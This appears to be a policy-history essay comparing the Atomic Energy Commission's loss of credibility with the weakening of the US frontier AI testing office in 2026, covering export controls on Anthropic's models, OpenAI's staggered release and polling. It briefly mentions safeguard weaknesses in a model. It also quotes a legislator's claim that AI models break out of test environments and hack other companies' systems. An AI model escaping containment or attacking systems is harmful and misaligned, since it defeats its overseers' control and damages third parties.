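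Within weeks, the AEC lost in court. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to examine environmental questions at a licence hearing only if someone raised them. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and on 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, and the other commissioners decided not to appeal. In October he told an industry audience not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles".

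In all three disputes, over heat, radiation and environmental reviews, the AEC had announced its position, and opponents attacked it in the press and the courts without needing secret information.

### The emergency cooling tests

In the dispute over emergency cooling, the AEC did try to hide the evidence. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after it shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. Engineers had long assumed that even if the core melted, the building around the reactor would contain the radioactivity. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that in the new, larger reactors the building might not contain it. Public safety now depended much more on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested at full size.

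In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small trials in which they heated a model core electrically, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break. The model was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches for the core of a power reactor, and differed from a real reactor in other ways. The results undermined the methods that engineers used to predict that existing plants would be safe, but did not show that those plants would fail.

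The AEC tried to keep the test results from the public and even from the Joint Committee, its closest ally in Congress. Utilities were complaining about licensing delays, and the commission was seeking President Nixon's support for its breeder reactors. It hoped to settle the problem quietly with interim safety rules, which it announced in June 1971. But news of the tests got out, and even friendly observers criticised how the AEC had handled them.

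Daniel Ford, one of the most effective critics of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), started with a public document. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* recounts that in spring 1971 Ford, who was teaching himself about reactors, noticed an announcement in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, giving the public thirty days to request a hearing on a new plant at Plymouth, Massachusetts. No newspaper had mentioned it. Ford decided to make sure there was a hearing, and began by writing to the Boston papers. He later represented the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that dismissed the AEC's interim rules as vague and meaningless.

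The AEC opened national hearings on emergency cooling in early 1972, hoping to avoid repeating the argument over every plant. The hearings took 135 days spread over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. Testimony revealed that the commission's own experts disagreed about the interim rules, and the disagreement made front-page news. The final rule changed the interim ones in small but important ways. The AEC, then, had not been far wrong on the technical questions, but by the end of the hearings it had lost much of its credibility.

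### Measuring the change in attention

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones use nuclear power as a leading example of what they call a policy monopoly, in which a small group controls both the institutions that decide an issue and the way most people understand it. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones 1991) sets out the research behind their later book on how political attention shifts. They tracked attention in the press by coding magazine articles listed in the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, and attention among politicians by using published records of congressional hearings. *Studying Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson) describes how this work on nuclear power and eight other subjects grew into a larger database covering the decades since the Second World War.

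Baumgartner and Jones measure how much attention an issue receives separately from whether that attention is favourable. The distinction matters for the AEC because it got plenty of publicity in the 1950s, much of it about cheap electricity. They argue that every policy has competing images, but the public tends to notice only one at a time. People associated nuclear power with progress in 1955 and with danger and deviousness two decades later. As the image changed, opponents also took their case to courts, state governments and other congressional committees, which secrecy and the Joint Committee's monopoly had kept closed to them.

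Public opinion changed later than these institutions did. In 1971, the year of the Calvert Cliffs ruling, 58 per cent of Americans were still willing to have a nuclear plant in their community, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). By 1980, 63 per cent were opposed. The AEC was therefore in serious trouble while most people still accepted the plants it licensed. A fairly small number of scientists, lawyers, reporters and local residents caused most of that trouble.

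### Why Congress abolished the commission

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), two new agencies began work the following January. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. The Department of Energy (2025) attributes the AEC's abolition to "various factors", and good evidence supports three of them.

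The energy crisis is the most likely reason for the timing. Arab oil producers began an embargo in October 1973, and in November Nixon asked Congress to consider his plans for the energy agencies separately from the rest of his reorganisation so that they would pass faster. But he had proposed splitting the AEC that June, before the embargo. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill, shows how his plans had changed. In 1971 he wanted a new department to control the AEC's research money while the commission carried on. By 1973 he wanted one agency for all energy research, with the AEC's laboratories as the obvious core, which left the regulators without an agency.

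Complaints about the conflict of interest were much older. Congressional staff had considered separating promotion from regulation after the Detroit dispute, but decided there were too few qualified people for two agencies. According to the committee's figures, regulation received $9 million in 1969, less than 4 per cent of what the AEC spent on regulating and developing civilian reactors combined. By 1974 it received $54 million, still only 14 per cent. Critics objected that the AEC was policing an industry it promoted. The hope of faster licences gave the industry its own reason to support a separate regulator.

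Distrust had its greatest influence on the details of the law. Nixon's bill would have renamed the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission and left its regulatory staff organised as before. The Senate committee rewrote this part to make companies report safety defects, make the new regulator tell the public promptly about abnormal events at plants, and give citizen groups better access to safety studies. The final law kept the first two requirements. Legislators who worried only about oil, or about an agency with two jobs, would have had little reason to add them.

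Party control explains very little here. Republicans held the White House and Democrats held Congress throughout, and both supported the split.

The AEC's two halves also fared differently.

| | Weapons | Civilian reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy after 1954 | Most information stayed classified | Much was public, though the AEC withheld some safety findings |
| Who could challenge decisions | Very few people, except over fallout | Neighbours, states, campaign groups and courts |
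| Who bore the cost | People exposed to fallout; taxpayers | Communities near plants; utilities facing delays |
| What happened in 1974 | Moved to the research agency largely intact | Regulation went to a new commission with stronger duties to disclose |

The weapons programme would probably have survived in some form whatever the public knew, because no American government of the time would have given up nuclear weapons. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence that secrecy works when it is thorough enough.

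### Did concealment make the reaction worse?

Secrecy kept the weapons programme out of ordinary politics for about eight years, until the Bikini test. A 1954 law ended most of the secrecy around reactors, and after that the AEC relied on public goodwill and on disclosing as little as it could. That approach lasted until the late 1960s. The disputes of those years would have hurt the AEC even if it had published everything, and the Vietnam War had already made many Americans suspicious of official experts. One student who heard a radiation scientist debate a critic of the AEC said the scientist "sounds good, but we can't believe him" because he worked for the government.

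Still, hiding the cooling tests appears to have made matters much worse. Walker and Wellock, who were the NRC's own historians, conclude that the AEC lent credence to the charge that it cared more about promoting nuclear power than about safety. The AEC would have faced delays and hostile questions if it had published the results with an honest account of how little a 9-inch model could prove. It faced them anyway, and by then its assurances about other risks had become harder to believe.

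The NRC is a rough comparison, since it survived a far worse accident than any at a commercial plant under the AEC. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread their instruments, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Officials contradicted one another for days about whether a hydrogen bubble might explode, and about 144,000 people left the area. A presidential inquiry recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but President Carter kept the commission and gave its chairman more authority. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for several months, tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and then licensed more than 40 reactors over the next nine years. Wellock and Boyle write that it also survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s.

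The NRC had no duty to promote reactors, so people had less reason to think it was hiding something to protect the industry. It also helped that very little radiation escaped and that Congress had no other agency ready to take over. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a nuclear regulator could survive a great deal of hostile publicity.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2026

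The NRC's later troubles have come mainly from people who think it regulates too much. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, describes a "near-death experience" for the agency in the 1990s. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, responding to industry complaints, threatened it with deep budget cuts, and it moved towards lighter oversight of low-risk matters. Few voters would have noticed. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties. The act told the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and to avoid unnecessarily limiting nuclear power's benefits, which slightly weakened the separation between safety and promotion that Congress had created fifty years earlier.

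President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. He directed the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, to reconsider the principle that even tiny doses of radiation carry some risk, and to rewrite its rules. The following month he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without citing any of the causes that the 1974 law requires. Hanson had made no notorious decision, and there had been no recent scandal at the NRC. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the FTC makes a similar dismissal much harder to challenge, since the NRC also writes binding rules.

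The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it licenses, but Congress still has to appropriate the money. When federal funding lapsed in October 2025, the commission stopped normal operations. According to a notice on its web page for Wellock and Boyle's history, essential safety work and work designated as critical, including tasks set by the president's order, would continue. In July 2026 the rules were still being rewritten, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), the think tank that published the study by Longstreth and colleagues. The think tank supports reform but recommends more targeted changes.

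The NRC therefore still exists and still licenses every commercial reactor, but it has lost much of its independence. The president who weakened it did not need a public outcry to do so, and wanted faster approvals rather than the more frequent refusals that the AEC's opponents had wanted in 1971.

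## Washington's frontier AI decisions in 2026

Nuclear power took about two decades to turn from a symbol of progress into a public controversy, while frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, became front-page news within weeks. In early April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and said it was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding exploitable software flaws. By mid-June, the company had withdrawn a public version from every user because of a US government directive.

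The government already had a small technical office for testing such models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it had no power to block releases. Between April and July, CAISI lost two directors, and senior officials told it to stop publishing its evaluations.

### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department created the office in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction, and called it the AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards agency. In August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*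 (2026) points out that they did not provide for public reporting of the results or cover every frontier company.

Donald Trump cancelled Biden's main executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. The institute survived, but in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from its name. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new version "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Lutnick also promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". In fact, the office had never been able to impose standards on anyone.

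Testing continued under the new name. In May 2026 the office announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Companies often gave it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so evaluators could see what a model could do if someone bypassed them. Experts from other agencies took part through a task force, and some tests could take place in classified settings.

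CAISI had about $15 million for 2026: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Even so, CAISI had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, had led OpenAI's work on making models behave as people intend.

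CAISI had no legal insulation. No statute set out its duties, and its director had neither a fixed term nor protection from removal. Companies did not have to give it their models, and neither they nor other agencies had to act on what it found.

### A director for four days

Anthropic's Mythos model drew much more senior officials into frontier AI policy. Anthropic limited access to about 40 organisations, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using the model. On 17 April an official said the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, would meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss the model (Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

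That month the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, Anthropic, to run CAISI. Four days after Burns started, the White House intervened and the job went to someone else. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still joining. But MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that Burns had to leave because the White House realised Burns had worked for Anthropic.

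Anthropic was on bad terms with the administration at the time. Earlier that year, it had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall was in charge when CAISI announced its new agreements on 5 May. Later that month the Commerce Department removed a section about them from its website without explanation.

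### The order of 2 June

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), setting up a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before their release. The order told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) to design the process within 60 days.

First, they would develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A company could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to select those partners. The order did not authorise the government to require a licence or advance approval.

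The order required the agencies in charge to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but it did not mention CAISI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order provided no new money, did not define a covered frontier model, and allowed companies to decline to take part.

A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested while the government put the order into effect (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. Concern was growing at the time that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

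That concern gives some reason for secrecy, since an attacker could use a detailed public evaluation to choose a model. But the instruction also followed a dispute about who should do the testing. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The *Journal* described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside the government.

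### Ninety minutes to comply

On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was available to the public.

On 12 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a weakness in Fable's safeguards, as Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS News. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

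The United States had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the administration was probably relying on a 2018 law that treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Congress had therefore already given the department a power strong enough to take a leading AI product off the market, and the department could use it without CAISI's agreement.

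The losses were easy to identify. Anthropic lost the use of its newest products, and its customers lost tools they had begun to rely on. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its lost access. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter objecting that the directive had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems.

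### How serious was the weakness?

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's side the next day. He said that the government had told Anthropic about the weakness, that Amodei had called it minor and refused to fix it, and that the administration had then reluctantly imposed the controls.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a second reason for the export limits. A person familiar with the matter said officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If so, a foreign government might have used the model or tried to copy it. But an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access when it discussed the weakness or the controls. The report did not establish which group was involved or how it gained access.

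Anthropic replied that the government had sent no details of its concern and had offered only verbal evidence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could already do the same things. Anthropic added that no developer could yet build perfect safeguards, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

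Both sides agreed that a weakness existed but disagreed about how serious it was and whether Anthropic had refused to address it. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company denied that it had refused. Anthropic probably had the better case on the weakness's seriousness. Amrith Ramkumar, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, told PBS that many security experts who had seen Amazon's report thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic later tested several older, less capable models and found that they could produce the same results.

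Still, officials had reason to be nervous, because Anthropic had spent two months warning that Mythos could do severe harm. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) argued that the company bore some responsibility for any overreaction, because it had lobbied harder than anyone for the government to take AI's dangers seriously.

### The claim of retaliation

Some people saw the directive as punishment for Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon, a case Brown makes in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason. Federal judge Rita Lin had temporarily blocked the supply-chain designation and found no legitimate basis for treating the company as a potential saboteur. Anthropic had also told the government about Fable several times before its release, and officials had not objected. The day after the directive, Hegseth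 boasted online that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Brown also thought it strange to call a model too dangerous for Canadians but safe for any American.

The last point is weaker than it looks, because export controls restrict foreigners by design and the administration may simply have used the quickest power it had. Sacks and a White House official who spoke to Axios both denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Officials complained to Axios that Anthropic communicated badly, which suggests personal dislike made a technical disagreement harder to settle.

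The administration's next actions are also evidence against a pure vendetta. It lifted the controls within three weeks, and before then it asked Anthropic's main competitor to limit a release too. The old quarrel may well have affected how harshly officials acted on 12 June, but they seem to have been worried about more than one company.

### How access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result an uneasy truce. Lutnick said the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

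Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models, warn it about serious weaknesses and provide computing power for its tests. It made these promises voluntarily, but only after learning how quickly the government could shut down its products. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to avoid a second shutdown.

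When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office raised concerns. The government then asked OpenAI to start with a small group of customers, whom the government would approve case by case. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, officials wanted intelligence agencies to find possible threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported on 26 June that OpenAI had agreed to the request.

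OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. The government later approved the wider release.

The administration had therefore used three different ways of controlling releases within a month.

| | Executive order, 2 June | Anthropic directive, 12 June | OpenAI request, late June |
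|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Officials in charge | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Commerce Department, under White House influence | National cyber director and White House science office |
| When it applied | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Three days after public release | Before general release |
| Who could use the model | The government, then trusted partners | Only US nationals, but in practice nobody | A small group of approved customers |

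HSF Kramer questions how voluntary this was. Companies now know that if they refuse a request, the government can impose export controls. This gives officials a lot of influence without requiring them to publish a standard, explain a decision or defend it at a hearing.

### The testers' small part

CAISI had tested the model days before the directive. Officials briefed Fall on the model's technical abilities, and Fall met with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday. Yet the evaluations seem to have had little influence on the outcome, according to Transformer, which describes the directive as the result of a contest among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick, whose department formally made the decision, apparently had less influence.

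Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon had taken its concerns to Bessent, although the treasury secretary did not directly oversee AI testing. One source explained that companies and critical infrastructure operators trusted him.

CAISI had some part in the settlement. Its researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic had an interest in reporting this, and because CAISI was not publishing such evaluations, outsiders had to rely on the company's account of the findings.

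### Two letters and a resignation

Members of both parties objected to the instruction to stop publishing. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the head of the White House science office to let CAISI keep working and, as far as possible, keep publishing. In the letter, which Senator Budd's office (2026) released, he praised the NSA's expertise but argued that open results helped American researchers and companies. CAISI's earlier reports had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

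Fall resigned as CAISI's director on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Until then, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also run CAISI.

On 13 August Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to Lutnick to ask why CAISI had lost two leaders and stopped publishing some of its findings. He noted that Trump's own AI plan had directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party messages and to publish the results where appropriate (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). According to press reports, CAISI's latest evaluations no longer included this information.

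Under the publishing ban, the government withheld its findings on American models, but officials evidently still allowed some reports about foreign competitors. In July CAISI and Britain's AISI released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. CAISI also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, a week after the *Journal* reported the ban.

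### The office in late 2026

Trump signed another order on 29 September, replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains that the new term better reflects the technology's promise. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

In early November, the US center for AI safety still had no permanent director. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Critics feared that political officials might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.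 The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

Late that month, the office's website still described it as industry's main point of contact for testing, with tasks that included voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations (NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). The office therefore entered December with its formal role largely intact, although it had changed in practice.

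| | Before Mythos | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Mostly specialist coverage | National news stories and letters from Congress |
| Who bore the cost of its work | No obvious group | Still no obvious group |
| What shielded it | Nothing in law | Nothing in law |
| Existence | An office within NIST | The same office under a new name |
| Powers | Voluntary testing and published evaluations | Voluntary testing, with much less published |
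| Independence | Answered to the Commerce Department | Acting director and informal reporting to the White House |

### Why the office lost ground

The obscurity argument is that politicians turn on an agency once it visibly hurts identifiable people. CAISI does not fit that pattern, since it had not blocked a model or cost a company any sales. The firms it tested were among its supporters. In early June, OpenAI had asked the government to strengthen it, and Anthropic cited its researchers' opinion in defence of Fable. The officials who imposed losses that month worked elsewhere, and nothing in the reports suggests that they lost power as a result.

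CAISI seems to have suffered from growing attention to frontier models. When few senior officials cared about these models, there was little reason for them to mind what a NIST office tested or published. After Mythos, the results could affect national security and the value of some of the country's largest companies, so more people with power wanted to control those results. An agency may find this kind of attention harder to avoid than backlash, because it can come before the agency has made any unpopular decisions.

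Burns's ties to Anthropic are probably a better explanation for that dismissal, but they can't account for the order to stop publishing, which came when Fall, a former Trump appointee, was in charge. Party conflict doesn't explain the timing either. The office survived the change of president in 2025 with a new name and kept testing, and most of the damage came more than a year later under the same administration. Partisanship may still have made the office easier to push aside, since Biden's administration had founded it. But members of Congress from both parties defended it, and some wanted to write it into law and give it more money.

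The experience of Britain's AISI suggests that attention does not always have this effect. Like CAISI, AISI lacks direct regulatory powers and tested the same American models, yet Transformer found that it had more influence across its government. Its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic listed several weaknesses that AISI had found in their new models, but none that CAISI had found. Britain is not an ideal comparison, though, because its government was not deciding whether to restrict some of the country's most valuable companies.

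CAISI is also a poor test of legal insulation because it had none. The White House could remove its director in four days without stating a cause. The case therefore can't show whether a fixed term, a separate income or a legal duty to publish would have protected CAISI. It covers only one unprotected technical office over about eight months, when officials also had a plausible security reason for keeping more of its results secret.

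### An agency on the nuclear model

Khanna has called for a much stronger body, an independent AI agency modelled on nuclear regulation. Opponents object that it would stall the industry.

They have a point about speed. A reactor runs for decades, whereas Anthropic released Mythos 5 two months after it announced the first Mythos. An 18-month review, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's limit for new reactors, would span several generations of AI models, and companies might wait for permission to sell products that were already out of date.

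The government was already restricting AI companies in June 2026. One lost its best product with 90 minutes' notice, and another had to clear its first customers with the government. A regulator with published tests and a deadline of a few weeks might cause less disruption. That would depend largely on how strict its standard was and whether a model could go on sale if the regulator missed its deadline. Anthropic's warning about a halt to all new releases concerned a standard that no developer could meet, so it would apply equally to an independent agency that demanded perfect safeguards.

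The proposed agency's independence is harder to secure. An agency that could license or refuse an AI model would almost certainly fall under the Supreme Court's June ruling on the FTC, so a president could dismiss its members after one unwelcome decision. Congress might be able to protect members from dismissal if the body only tested models and reported to Congress. The law could require such a body to publish, a duty CAISI lacked, but it would have no more power than CAISI to stop a release.

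## Whether AI decisions could stay out of public view

An agency that only tested AI models would make few decisions that anyone outside the industry noticed. An agency that could block a release, slow the whole industry or weigh AI's effect on jobs would be much harder to overlook. How exposed such an agency would be depends on salience as well as visibility, and AI has been more visible than salient. In 2026 decisions about single models made the national news, yet very few voters called AI the country's biggest problem.

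### What voters tell pollsters

Most Americans want rules for AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults from 24–27 September, 91 per cent considered AI guardrails important and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac also found that 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

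Pollsters get very different results when they ask people to rank AI against other concerns. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked likely voters to choose the "biggest issue facing the country today", then the second biggest. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC let people name several issues that mattered to their vote in the November midterm elections. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues they expected to matter most to voters.

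| Poll | What it measured | AI | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punchbowl News, April 2026, senior congressional staff | Expected top three issues for voters | 6% (including data centres) | Cost of living, 93% |
| Echelon Insights, 11–14 June, 1,012 likely voters | Single biggest issue | 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October, 1,119 adults | Among the most important issues in their vote | 35% | The economy, 85% |

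Most of the difference between 1 and 35 per cent probably comes from the wording. Someone who worries mainly about rent and somewhat about AI counts towards AI's total only if the pollster accepts more than one answer. Echelon's question is closer to the traditional one about the nation's most important problem, on which most subjects that agencies handle score near zero. By that standard AI is no more salient than electricity regulation, but 35 per cent is still a lot of voters who care about it.

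Echelon's poll shows that AI was still not a leading concern for voters after two months of prominent coverage of Anthropic's Mythos model. The poll can't show how voters reacted to the government's restriction of Anthropic's models, because interviews began the day before the restriction and ended two days after.

While AI has low salience with voters, a politician can win few votes by attacking an AI agency, and broad support for rules makes the attack riskier. The Federal Trade Commission had no such support in 1978. However, these polls asked about guardrails in general, and people who favour safety standards may object to one that takes away a tool they use at work.

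### What could raise AI's salience

Data centres are already drawing public attention to AI in some places. In Echelon's poll, 62 per cent of likely voters opposed an AI data centre in their community, more than the 57 per cent who opposed a nuclear power plant. Opposition to the data centre fell only to 58 per cent after respondents saw several arguments in favour. In September Quinnipiac put opposition at 72 per cent. Gallup found in October that 30 per cent of registered voters considered data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address," Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes. Angry neighbours may blame an agency that tests models, even though it has no say over where companies build.

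A serious accident could have a similar effect nationwide, as thalidomide did for drug regulation. Supporters of new laws already point to smaller incidents. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said in November that companies' own models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

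The parties may also start competing over the issue. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, which leaves a large group of voters for either to win. Senator Bernie Sanders told CNN after the midterms that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country". Sanders wants to pause advanced AI, so he has a reason to overstate the issue's importance, but the AP-NORC figure gives his claim some support. Candidates are already preparing for 2028. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists articles by a Republican and a Democratic member of Congress who each urge their own party to offer voters safeguards.

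A regulator may be fairly safe if both parties compete to look tougher on AI companies. It would be in more danger if the parties took opposite sides, because each election could then bring in a majority that had promised to dismantle it.

### Releasing and blocking models

When a Commerce Department directive forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, customers noticed the same evening. Six days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, worried about the precedent, asked the department to explain its legal authority, technical evidence and criteria (Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). This was closer to ordinary oversight than to backlash, since they asked for reasons and did not try to take away the department's power.

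The reaction might have been stronger if the government had chosen a more popular product. In Echelon Insights' June poll, about 77 per cent of likely voters used AI at least occasionally. Of those users, 9 per cent had used Anthropic's Claude models in the past week, while 50 per cent had used OpenAI's ChatGPT. Withdrawing every Claude model would therefore have affected about 7 per cent of likely voters, and withdrawing ChatGPT about 38 per cent. The legal power and the technical reasoning could be the same in both cases, but an agency that withdrew ChatGPT could hardly expect the issue to stay out of public view.

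A decision made before release is much easier to hide, because customers do not miss a product they have never used. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and that this arrangement resembles "a secret regulatory regime". The article names none of the models, and VandeHei could not establish why officials keep these decisions quiet.

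That kind of secrecy depends on the company. A developer may stay silent to keep officials friendly or to prevent customers from hearing that the government considers its model dangerous. But it can go public whenever silence stops being useful, and the officials know this. The developer is also likely to be the only party outside government that knows enough to challenge the officials' decisions. Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict that large companies do well under these conditions, even when the decisions restrict them.

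Decisions about releasing AI models can stay out of public view for a while if the agency makes them early and the company cooperates. An agency should not count on either condition. It has a better chance of keeping the public from paying much attention to these decisions, by acting before people depend on a model and by making approval so routine that only refusals make news.

### Jobs and the dismissal of a statistician

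A regulator that had to weigh AI's effect on employment would be dealing with the subject voters care about most. In the June poll, 29 per cent chose the cost of living as the biggest issue and 10 per cent chose jobs and the economy. People who lose work to AI will probably choose one of those issues too, so the 1 per cent figure for AI understates how many voters might come to care about a decision on AI and jobs.

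Gallup found in September that 27 per cent of American workers worry technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven percentage points more than a year earlier (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

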